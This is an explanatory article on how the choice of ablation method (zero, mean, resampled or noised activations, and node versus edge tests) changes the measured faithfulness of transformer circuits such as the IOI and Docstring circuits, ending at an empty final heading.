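# How the choice of ablation method affects the measured faithfulness of circuits in transformers

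## Circuits, ablation and the faithfulness score

In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, a circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. To test the claim, they usually disable the rest of the network by overwriting its activations (internal values) as the network runs, which is called ablation. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full network's output. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

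A faithfulness score depends heavily on what replaces the original activations. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the most studied circuit, in GPT-2 small, and reported in *Interpretability in the Wild* that it achieves 87% of the full model's performance on its task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and obtained scores above 100% and below 0% by varying the details of the ablation.

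### A transformer as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A transformer then processes these vectors in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable continuation.

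Heads and MLPs do not pass their output only to the next layer. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components read from that total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

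r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention heads and m is the output of the MLP. Because the layers only add, the output of a head in layer 2 is still one term of the sum that a head in layer 9 reads. A later component can cancel that term by writing its negative, but otherwise it persists. Elhage and colleagues show that one can multiply out the weights on either side of the stream and get "virtual weights" that connect any two layers directly, however many layers lie between them.

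Researchers can therefore draw a transformer as a graph in which every component is linked to every later one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states the rule that if a component f takes in a sum a + b, one arrow goes from a to f and another from b to f. The components are the nodes of the graph. Each arrow is an edge, which represents the contribution of one component's output to another's input. A path is a chain of edges from the model's input to its output.

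*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists the four paths through a simplified model with two attention layers: straight from the embedding to the logits, through the first layer only, through the second only, and through both. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of edges stays manageable. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Its algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose ablation barely changes the model's predictions. For one task, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges.

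A circuit is a subgraph, a chosen set of the model's nodes and edges, and the rest of the model is its complement. The graph depends partly on how the researcher divides up the model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers. Single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may spread over more than one layer. Including a head in a circuit may therefore also include other work that the head does.

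### The indirect object identification task

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

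A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues attribute roughly this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use this information to steer the attention of later heads away from "John". Name mover heads, at the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Each node of the circuit is a head at a particular token position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of all such head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running normally throughout.

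To ablate a head, a researcher often needs activations from a second prompt, on which the task is absent or has a different answer. This is called the corrupted prompt, and the original is called the clean prompt. Wang and colleagues built corrupted prompts from the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so no name repeats and there is no right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead changed the second "John" to "Mary", which keeps the sentence a valid IOI prompt but makes "John" the right answer.

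The two corruptions give different tests. An activation from the corrupted run carries no evidence for either John or Mary if the corruption uses three unrelated names, but it carries evidence for the wrong one if the corruption swaps the name.

### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues compared the tests in seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. They describe each test by six choices.

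Granularity is how finely the researcher divides the model. The nodes may be whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons. The researcher can also give each head three separate inputs, since separate readings of the stream determine what the head looks for (the query), where it finds it (the key) and what it copies (the value).

The component type is what the researcher overwrites, which can be nodes, edges or paths. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes the input of only one receiver. Ablating individual paths is more specific still, but there are usually too many to test. When a circuit contains a head but only a few of its connections, a node-level test keeps the head's whole output and so also preserves connections outside the circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a circuit-finding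 competition in which a circuit that includes a node counts as including all the node's outgoing edges. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by its nodes.

The replacement value is the value that ablation substitutes for the original activation. It has the most variants, and most of the dispute is about it.

When a circuit's description includes token positions, a test can either apply them or keep the circuit's heads at every token. The name mover heads, for example, act at the last token, so a test that applies positions keeps them there and ablates them at every other token in the sentence.

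Activation patching can go in two directions. The researcher can run the model on the clean prompt and insert corrupted activations to see what breaks the behaviour, or run it on the corrupted prompt and insert clean activations to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these noising and denoising, and stress that they are not symmetric. Suppose component R works only if both P and Q deliver a clean signal. Corrupting either of them in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. If P or Q alone is enough for R, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

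The last choice is whether to ablate the circuit or its complement. On a clean prompt, the behaviour should survive ablating the complement but not ablating the circuit. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, but restoring the complement's should not. Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough, but they are not equally strict. Miller and colleagues note that when a researcher restores the circuit's nodes on a corrupted prompt, the clean signal can still leak out along edges outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this leak.

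The test that Wang and colleagues used for IOI and the one built into ACDC agree on two of the six:

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Mean | Activation from a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | All |
| Direction | Clean run, signal destroyed | Clean run, signal destroyed |
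| Set ablated | Complement | Complement |

### What each replacement removes and keeps

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. This removes everything the component contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Removing that constant part is a problem because later components may have come to depend on the component's average output as a fixed offset, and zero is not inherently neutral. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but still uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with means as a check.

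Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a stated set of prompts. Averaging removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. If a head outputs a different name on each prompt, its mean no longer identifies any one name, but it may still encode that a name belongs in that position.

The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. In every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each template, because the fifth token, for example, may be a verb in one template and a noun in another, and averaging across templates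 would have blurred grammatical information they wanted to keep. Optimal ablation also inserts a constant, but uses the one that gives the lowest loss.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another prompt, the donor. It is also called activation patching or interchange ablation, though some researchers use "activation patching" for any kind of replacement, including zeros. Resampling keeps the information the two prompts share and replaces the rest with the donor's. If the donor has the opposite answer, the inserted information favors the wrong name.

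In noise ablation, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that matter, such as the second "John", then runs the model and uses the activations from that run. Zhang and Nanda scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The noise obscures which word was in that position and leaves the other words unchanged. The method uses no second prompt, so there is no alternative right answer. However, the noisy vector doesn't correspond to a real word, so later layers may receive inputs unlike any in training. Noise also doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that a model can still recover the correct completion with slightly less noise than the method's original users chose.

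### From a run to a score

Write M for the full model, C for the circuit with its complement ablated, and m for the margin, that is, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The score that Miller and colleagues apply to IOI is the logit difference recovered:

logit difference recovered = 100 × m(C) / m(M)

A circuit that scores 100% has the same margin as the full model, and one that scores below zero prefers the wrong name. Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.46 between the two average margins. This is 13% of the full model's margin of 3.56, so the circuit scored 87%. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts gives a different result from taking the percentage of the averages.

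The second common formula adds a baseline, the model with every component ablated, written ∅:

normalised faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer this version in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, because both ends of the scale are easy to interpret. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model. Without the baseline, a circuit can get credit for a margin that remains even when the whole graph is ablated.

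Both formulas can give scores above 100%. The IOI circuit includes some heads that push against the right answer, and a circuit that left them out could outperform the full model. Whether a score above 100% is good depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model, and they propose a separate measure for each. Both measures use the curve of normalised faithfulness against circuit size. The area under the curve measures performance, and the area between the curve and the line at 1 measures how far the circuit departs from the model in either direction.

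Conmy and colleagues compare whole probability distributions over next tokens instead of margins. They use the KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's distribution is from the model's, so a perfect score is 0.

### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits in parallel, each enough to produce the answer. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out the other.

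Completeness tests for such omissions by ablating the circuit and running the complement. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the behaviour should disappear. In the normalised form that Arora and colleagues use, the formula is the one for faithfulness with the complement in place of the circuit:

completeness = (m(complement) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. In the model with two parallel sub-circuits, ablating one doesn't change the margin because the other still runs, so completeness is 1, the worst possible value.

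Wang and colleagues set a harder standard, which is that for every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave similar margins. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so they sampled some at random, removed whole classes of heads together, and searched for the subsets that did the most damage. The first two methods found only small differences, but the search found subsets where the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. The IOI circuit is therefore incomplete by this standard, although it is fairly faithful.

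Minimality guards against including unnecessary nodes, since the entire model is trivially faithful and complete. It requires that for every node v in the circuit, there is a set K of other circuit nodes such that removing v after removing K noticeably changes the margin. K is needed because of redundancy. If a circuit contains two parallel sub-circuits that do the same job, removing a node from the first changes nothing unless the second has also been removed. Every head in the IOI circuit met this requirement, some with an effect of only about 1% of the full margin.

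Papers define these terms differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, defines "faithfulness" as a KL divergence and "minimality" as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps.

### One circuit, three scores

A small invented model shows how the replacement value alone can move the score. Let the margin for the right answer be

a·g + d

The circuit supplies a, the signal indicating which name is correct, and a = 2 on this prompt. The complement supplies g and d. The factor g amplifies the circuit's signal and equals 3 on every prompt. One can think of g as the part of the model that detects that a name should come next. The term d is weak additional evidence about the answer. It is +1 on this prompt, −1 on a donor prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 on average. The full model's margin is ag + d = 2 × 3 + 1 = 7.

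Testing the circuit means keeping a and ablating g and d:

| Replacement for g and d | g | d | Margin | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 3 | +1 | 7 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 6 | 86% |
| Resample | 3 | −1 | 5 | 71% |

Under zero ablation the circuit still supplies its signal, but nothing amplifies it, and the margin vanishes. The score of 0% correctly shows that the circuit cannot produce the behaviour without support. Because g never varies, its mean is 3, so mean ablation leaves the amplifier intact and removes only the evidence in d. The resulting 86% measures how well the circuit identifies the name when the general setting is given. Resampling also preserves g, but it replaces d with the donor's evidence for the other name. This slightly counteracts the circuit's signal, and the score falls to 71%. The circuit is the same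 in all three tests, with a equal to 2, and the scores differ because each ablation method tests it under different conditions.

The score also depends on the baseline, which is the margin with everything ablated. Suppose that a, like d, averages 0 and changes sign on the donor prompt. The baseline is then 0 under zero or mean ablation, but −2 × 3 − 1 = −7 under resampling, because the model is in effect running the donor prompt. The normalised score for resampling becomes (5 + 7) / (7 + 7), which is 86%, the same as for mean ablation. The earlier gap between these two methods came from the donor prompt's effect on the margin, which the baseline takes into account. Zero ablation still gives 0%, because it removes the amplifier and changing the baseline doesn't restore it.

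Miller and colleagues saw the donor prompt push a real model away from the correct answer when they examined a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the rate for guessing among three options. Resample-ablating it gave 0%, because the donor prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

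## The view that the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude from differences of this kind that a set of prompts has no correct circuit until the researcher specifies how to isolate the circuit from the rest of the model. In their view, the ablation helps define the IOI task along with the prompts, rather than only measuring how much of the model's mechanism a proposed circuit contains. This is because the circuit doesn't have to do anything that the rest of the model still does after ablation.

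IOI is their main example. Before GPT-2 small can choose between "John" and "Mary", it has to establish that a name comes next and not, say, "the". They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include that step, since it removes the step from the complement. They recommend mean ablation, which leaves the expectation of a name in place, for researchers who want only the part that picks the right name. In the invented model above, a circuit has to include the factor g under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

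Two kinds of evidence support the view. In a 2024 paper, Miller and colleagues retested three circuits that other researchers had published in 2022 and 2023, and found that the circuits' faithfulness scores varied a great deal with the ablation method. These circuits came from models that were small for the time. They also studied a tiny model whose program they knew, and showed that the correct circuit changed with the ablation.

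### Seven studies, seven procedures

The seven earlier studies they compared dealt with gender bias, factual recall, IOI, docstrings, year ranges, athletes' sports and automated circuit discovery. To test their circuits, four studies overwrote nodes, two overwrote paths, and only ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, overwrote edges. ACDC differs from the study of year ranges, which overwrote paths, in only this one of the six choices.

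Two of the studies changed procedure between finding their circuit and testing it. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching paths, then tested it by ablating nodes. The Docstring researchers took token positions into account during the search but ignored them in the final test. Some of this had a practical reason, since according to Conmy and colleagues the Docstring researchers had no software that could ablate edges.

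### The IOI circuit

The published 87% comes from ablating nodes, with mean values, at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues varied all three choices, comparing nodes with edges, means with resampled activations, and a test that uses the circuit's token positions with one that ignores them. They computed the means over 100 prompts with three unrelated names, and took the resampled activations from prompts of the same kind.

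Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With mean ablation and specified token positions, the median prompt scored well over 100%, and the average was close to 150%, according to their post about the work. On average, then, the isolated circuit's margin in favor of the right name was about 1.5 times the full model's.

The margin rose even though the edge test removes more of the model. The edge test cuts connections that a node test keeps, such as the one from the previous token heads (which pass information about each token to the next token) to the name mover heads. Since removing these connections raised the margin, they must on balance have been lowering it.

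If the aim is to match the full model, the ideal score is 100%. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described scores 150% and the larger one they tested scores 87%, so the described circuit is less faithful despite its higher score. Miller and colleagues call the result concerning because ablating edges at specified positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed.

Resampling gave systematically lower scores than the mean. The difference was clear for nodes (p = 0.00001 on a t-test) but not statistically significant for edges. They also found that scores rise with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. They suspect that a mean over few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a mean over many only removes information. Resampling uses a single donor prompt, which amounts to a mean over one prompt, so its lower scores would fit the same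 explanation.

Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered the score consistently. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in their circuit if they had seen scores like these, and might have included different edges. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is a conjecture because Miller and colleagues rescored a fixed circuit and did not search for a new one.

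### The Docstring circuit

The Docstring circuit belongs to a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs. Its prompts contain a Python function with several arguments, followed by a docstring (a built-in description) that documents the arguments in order. Each prompt ends where the next argument's name should come. The researchers who found the circuit kept its heads, resampled all the others, and counted how often the right name had the highest logit. Keeping eight heads gave the right name on 42% of prompts, compared with 17% by chance. Keeping three more raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%.

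The enlarged circuit performs as well as the model by that test. Miller and colleagues found that this result depended on the details of the ablation. Resampling edges instead of nodes lowered the score so much that they thought the discoverers would have trusted their circuit significantly less. Mean-ablating edges raised the score again, enough that the discoverers might have trusted the circuit more. Restricting the circuit to the token positions the discoverers had specified reduced the score sharply for both nodes and edges, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions.

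Conmy and colleagues had already tested the circuit's edges under resampling, without separating token positions. They rebuilt the edge-level circuit from its discoverers' description and compared it with the eight heads and all their connections:

| Version tested | Edges kept | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 |
| Only the connections described | 37 | −1.6 |

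The eight heads with all their connections have more than twelve times as many edges as the described circuit. A node-level test therefore evaluates a much larger circuit than the one described, and a good result doesn't show that the described connections are enough.

The results for the two circuits also show that no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into another. Specifying token positions raised the IOI circuit's score and lowered the Docstring circuit's. Moving from nodes to edges raised the IOI score but, under resampling, lowered the Docstring score.

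From these cases Miller and colleagues draw their one firm rule, that the test should match the claim. If researchers specify a circuit by its edges, they should test it by ablating edges, and if they specify token positions, they should test it at those positions. This settles two of the six choices but not the replacement value, for which Miller and colleagues say there is often no clearly correct choice.

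### The Sports Players circuit

The third circuit comes from Pythia 2.8B, a language model. Each prompt gives one example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then names a second athlete whose sport the model must supply. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the correct sport has the highest logit among football, baseball and basketball.

Mean and resample ablation gave very different results. Under resampling, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, the same as for the model with everything ablated. The circuit never overcame the donor's evidence for another sport. Accuracy also measures only which sport ranks first, so a circuit could make the right sport considerably more likely and still score 0% if the donor's sport stayed ahead on every prompt.

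Miller and colleagues point out that this result does not refute the circuit's discoverers. The discoverers were trying to find where in the model the recall of facts takes place, and did not claim to have found everything the model needs to produce the answer. If recall takes place in the circuit, ablating the circuit should make the behaviour fail, and Miller and colleagues confirmed this with both kinds of ablation. Ablating the complement tests a stronger claim that the discoverers had not made, that the circuit can produce the answer on its own.

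### A model with a known program

Faithfulness scores can change with the ablation method even if there is a single correct circuit, because one test could be right and the others faulty. Checking this requires a model whose mechanism is already known, so Miller and colleagues used models built with Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer, with no training.

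Their main case is a model called X-Proportion, which outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers, each with one head and one MLP, but between the input and the output it uses only the first MLP and the second head.

The MLP marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The head then averages the marks over all tokens up to the current one. It needs the tokens' positions to select them, and it gets these through a direct edge from the input. This edge also carries the identity of each letter, which the head doesn't use.

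Suppose a researcher tests whether the circuit needs this edge, using z, w, w, y, x as the donor prompt. At the third position the model should average the marks 0, 1 and 0. Resampling the edge replaces the letter z with the donor's w but leaves the position unchanged. The marks reach the head through the MLP, which still runs on the original prompt, so the head averages the same three marks and still outputs 1/3. The researcher can therefore leave the edge out of the circuit.

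Zero ablation removes the position as well. Without it, the head cannot identify which tokens came before the current one and computes the wrong average, so the circuit must now include the edge. The prompts, weights and program are the same in both tests, so no further fact about the model can make one circuit right and the other wrong. The researcher has to decide whether working with positions is part of the task.

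### Why three algorithms seemed to fail

The same example explains a puzzling result in the paper that introduced ACDC. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other circuit-finding algorithms on two Tracr models, X-Proportion and one that reverses a list. The first alternative, Subnetwork Probing, uses gradient descent to learn which nodes it can ablate while keeping the output close to the full model's. The second, Head Importance Score for Pruning, uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each node and keeps the nodes with the largest effects.

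The researchers graded each algorithm by comparing its output with a reference circuit. They varied how readily the algorithm discards parts of the model and, at each setting, counted the reference edges it found and the other edges it wrongly included. The algorithms did not fully recover the reference circuits of these very simple models.

Miller and colleagues traced the failure to two mismatches. The algorithms searched with resampled activations, but the reference circuits contained the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. An algorithm that left out the position edge was therefore correct under resampling but was graded as having made an error. The second mismatch was that Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Score chose nodes, while the reference listed edges. Conmy and colleagues had converted each set of nodes into edges by including every connection between two chosen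 nodes. The edge between two important nodes can be unimportant, so this conversion could make a perfect result impossible.

Miller and colleagues replaced the reference with the edges that resampling requires and adapted the two node-based algorithms to work on edges. All three algorithms then recovered both models' circuits perfectly.

They could derive the new reference circuit from the program, which shows what information the edge carries, so they didn't have to adjust the reference to fit the output of any algorithm. Conmy and colleagues had already found that ACDC recovered the original reference perfectly at every threshold above zero when they searched with zeros instead of resampled activations. In both successful combinations, the reference matched the ablation used in the search.

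What a circuit has to supply depends on which information the ablation removes, more than on whether it uses zeros or resampled activations. Under resampling, the information removed depends on how the donor prompt differs from the original. Conmy and colleagues report that they randomised the positional information in their corrupted prompts for the Tracr tasks, because otherwise the search missed every component that depends only on position. Resampling from such prompts can destroy positional information too.

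The Tracr result proves that two reasonable ablations can require different circuits. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in trained language models or how large the difference is. Those models come with no program to check a circuit against, and many of their edges may carry information that stays constant across the prompts.

### Matching the ablation to the question

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter accepted most of this but objected to the conclusion that there is often no clearly correct method. If one states the question precisely enough, the commenter argued, there is a correct ablation for it. Someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation, for example. The commenter went on to sort the choices by the questions they suit:

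| Question about the circuit | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| What does it take to produce the behaviour from scratch? | Zero ablation |
| How does the circuit typically perform over a given set of prompts? | Resampling, with the mean as an approximation |
| How does it perform in the worst case? | The most damaging replacement |
| Is the circuit sufficient? | Ablate the complement, or restore the circuit in a corrupted run |
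| Is the circuit necessary? | Ablate the circuit, or restore the complement in a corrupted run |

Within the tests of sufficiency and necessity, the commenter borrowed the distinction between direct and indirect effects from the study of causation. Ablating everything outside the circuit isolates the circuit's direct effect on the output. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run also captures its indirect effect, which passes through the rest of the model. In this scheme, granularity and component type are part of neither question and determine only how finely a researcher can describe the answer.

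The authors agreed about zero ablation and said this was the point they had been trying to make. They also welcomed the link with causation and thought they should have emphasized it more. But they rejected two parts of the scheme. The commenter had treated the choice of token positions as a choice about the set of prompts, and the authors replied that it specifies where in the sentence each edge of the circuit exists. They also disagreed that the mean is only a substitute for resampling that saves compute. Both methods take about the same amount of compute, and resampling has the drawback of pushing the model towards one particular wrong output.

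The disagreement about the mean turned partly on what "resampling" refers to. Let x be the activations inside the circuit, y those outside it, and f(x, y) the resulting output. The commenter distinguished three quantities:

- f(x, E[y]), which is the output when y takes its average value, as in mean ablation
- f(x, y) for a single y from one donor, as in ordinary resampling
- E[f(x, y)], which is the average output over all donors

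The commenter regarded the last as the real target and the other two as ways of estimating it with little compute. If f is linear in y, mean ablation gives the target exactly. In the invented model from the previous section, a donor with the opposite answer gives a margin of 5 and a donor with the same answer gives 7. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 6, which is also the margin under mean ablation.

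The quantities can differ when parts of the complement interact. Suppose two components outside the circuit are both +1 on half of the donors and both −1 on the other half, and the model multiplies them. The product is always 1, so its average over donors is 1. But each component's mean is 0, so the product of the means is 0. Mean ablation therefore removes a contribution that is present on every prompt. So even when the question is precise, whether the mean is a good estimate depends on the model.

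In another comment, a reader corrected the advice about IOI. Mean ablation preserves the model's tendency to predict a name only if the mean is computed over prompts where a name should come next. A mean over ordinary web text should remove that tendency about as well as zero ablation does. The authors conceded that their wording had been imprecise. Choosing mean ablation therefore specifies a task only if the researcher also states which prompts were used to compute the mean.

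Zero ablation also has a drawback for finding the components that produce a behaviour from scratch, since the constant offsets it removes may have nothing to do with the task. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the Docstring task with both methods at the same threshold. With resampling, it kept 98 edges and the circuit's margin was 0.32, while with zeros it kept 177 edges and the margin was −2.895. Producing the behaviour from scratch may well take more edges, but the zero-ablation circuit had nearly twice as many and still scored the wrong name above the right one. A researcher can therefore have a good reason to choose zero ablation and still get a circuit that doesn't perform the behaviour.

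### What the claim implies

If the ablation helps to define the task, a faithfulness score describes a circuit and an ablation method together, so scores from different methods do not show which circuit is better. Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to algorithms that search for circuits. Researchers often grade these algorithms by their overlap with a published circuit, which can be misleading if that circuit was found with a different ablation. They recommend that researchers describe their procedure exactly and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform.

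Even if the ablation defines the task, a circuit can still do well or badly once the researcher has fixed the method. The view does not imply that every circuit is correct under some method, or that a low score can always be explained away. Under edge-level resampling, the 37 described edges of the Docstring circuit failed with a margin of −1.6, while a 258-edge circuit that ACDC found passed with 0.58, close to the full model's 0.48.

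Even if the ablation defines the task, the choice of ablation does not determine the model's mechanism. X-Proportion runs the same program whichever ablation a researcher applies, and the head uses positions in either case. Both circuits describe that program accurately, but they differ in how much of it is taken as given.

The claim also explains less of the variation in scores than the paper's general argument suggests. It fits the choice of replacement value well, since zeros, means and donors leave different information in the complement, but it fits the choice between nodes and edges poorly, because the tested circuit can change while the task stays the same. The IOI score also depends on the order in which results are averaged and the number of prompts used to compute the mean, which are matters of calculation and precision rather than of the task or the circuit. Restating the task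 more carefully won't help when a score changes for one of these reasons.

A separate question is whether researchers would find a substantially different circuit in a trained model if they used a different ablation. The Tracr experiment shows that this can happen in principle, and Miller and colleagues say only that it may happen for IOI. Experiments from 2026 on how the choice of ablation affects the ranking of competing circuits provide more direct evidence.

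Some recent work includes the ablation method in its definitions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with a "patching setting", which specifies what the researcher replaces outside the circuit and how they obtain the replacement values. The paper defines the circuit's logits only relative to that setting.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives a newer example of how much the ablation method can matter. It presents a way of training a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and its standard method is resampling. When the researchers switched to mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits from the original models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of the edges, and those that withstood a change of method generally kept most of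 the model. The researchers therefore caution that their edge counts do not imply that a circuit would work with all other activity set to zero.

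## The case for replacing activations with those from other prompts

Miller and colleagues hold that there is often no clearly correct replacement value. Other researchers think an activation that the model computed on another prompt is a sensible default. The model itself produces such values, so later components don't have to process anything artificial. If the researcher chooses that prompt well, the replacement removes only the information that the hypothesis is about.

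### Choosing what the donor changes

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the advantage with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations may encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Zeroing an activation affects the output if the activation matters for any of these. Patching in activations from another prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but not the landmark, which shows where the model stores the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, which shows where the model looks up the landmark's location. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, still teaches patching with a similar pair of landmarks, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

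The same precision limits what patching can find. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that distinguish the two people but misses those that detect a political leader or predict the name of a country, since these do the same thing on both prompts.

For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda list several donors for a prompt of the form "John and Mary … John", including these:

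| Donor | What patching locates |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name, with its position held fixed |
| John and Mary … Alice | Features specific to IOI, such as the repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

They advise using donor prompts that differ only slightly from the original when exploring, because a small difference narrows down what each component responds to. To confirm a circuit, they advise using donor prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions.

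A poor choice of donor prompt can hide important components. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" to "Mary" and patched heads one at a time, they missed most of the name mover heads. They found all three with almost every variant of the method when they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary". They therefore recommend corrupting different tokens in turn.

### Real activations and artificial ones

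Zhang and Nanda also tested whether artificial inputs disturb the model's mechanism. They corrupted the second "John" by either replacing it with the other name or adding random noise, then measured the attention of the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, out of a total of 1 across all tokens. After a swap, the attention pattern was the same but with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, the heads placed similar shares of their attention on the two names, 0.26 and 0.21.

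Restoring the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the full margin in the swapped prompt, with a score of 1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean margin. In the noisy prompt, the score was only 0.49. The noise had apparently damaged something besides the information about which name was repeated.

The choice also affected results on factual recall in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. The MLPs around layer 16 seemed especially important with noise, but this peak was much weaker with swapped subjects. Across the settings tested, noise gave peaks two to five times as high. Noise doesn't always exaggerate, though, since swaps gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

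Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever the prompts allow them, and suggest that any method that produces unfamiliar activations, including ablation, may have the same problem as noise. They call their evidence tentative, and they didn't compare swaps with zeros or means. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), nonetheless cites them when it lists several methods, including zero and mean ablation, and singles out resampling as the one that keeps the model's behaviour consistent. Noise three standard deviations wide may disrupt the model far more than a mean does, so the experiment supports the general worry about unfamiliar activations more than it supports the review's preference for resampling.

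Realistic donors also complicate scoring. After a swap, the model gives the originally correct name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head that works against this name can barely lower that probability. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two such heads when they scored by probability, but found both with the logit difference, which has no such floor. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model may lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. They suggest checking the two logits separately.

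### What it means for a part not to matter

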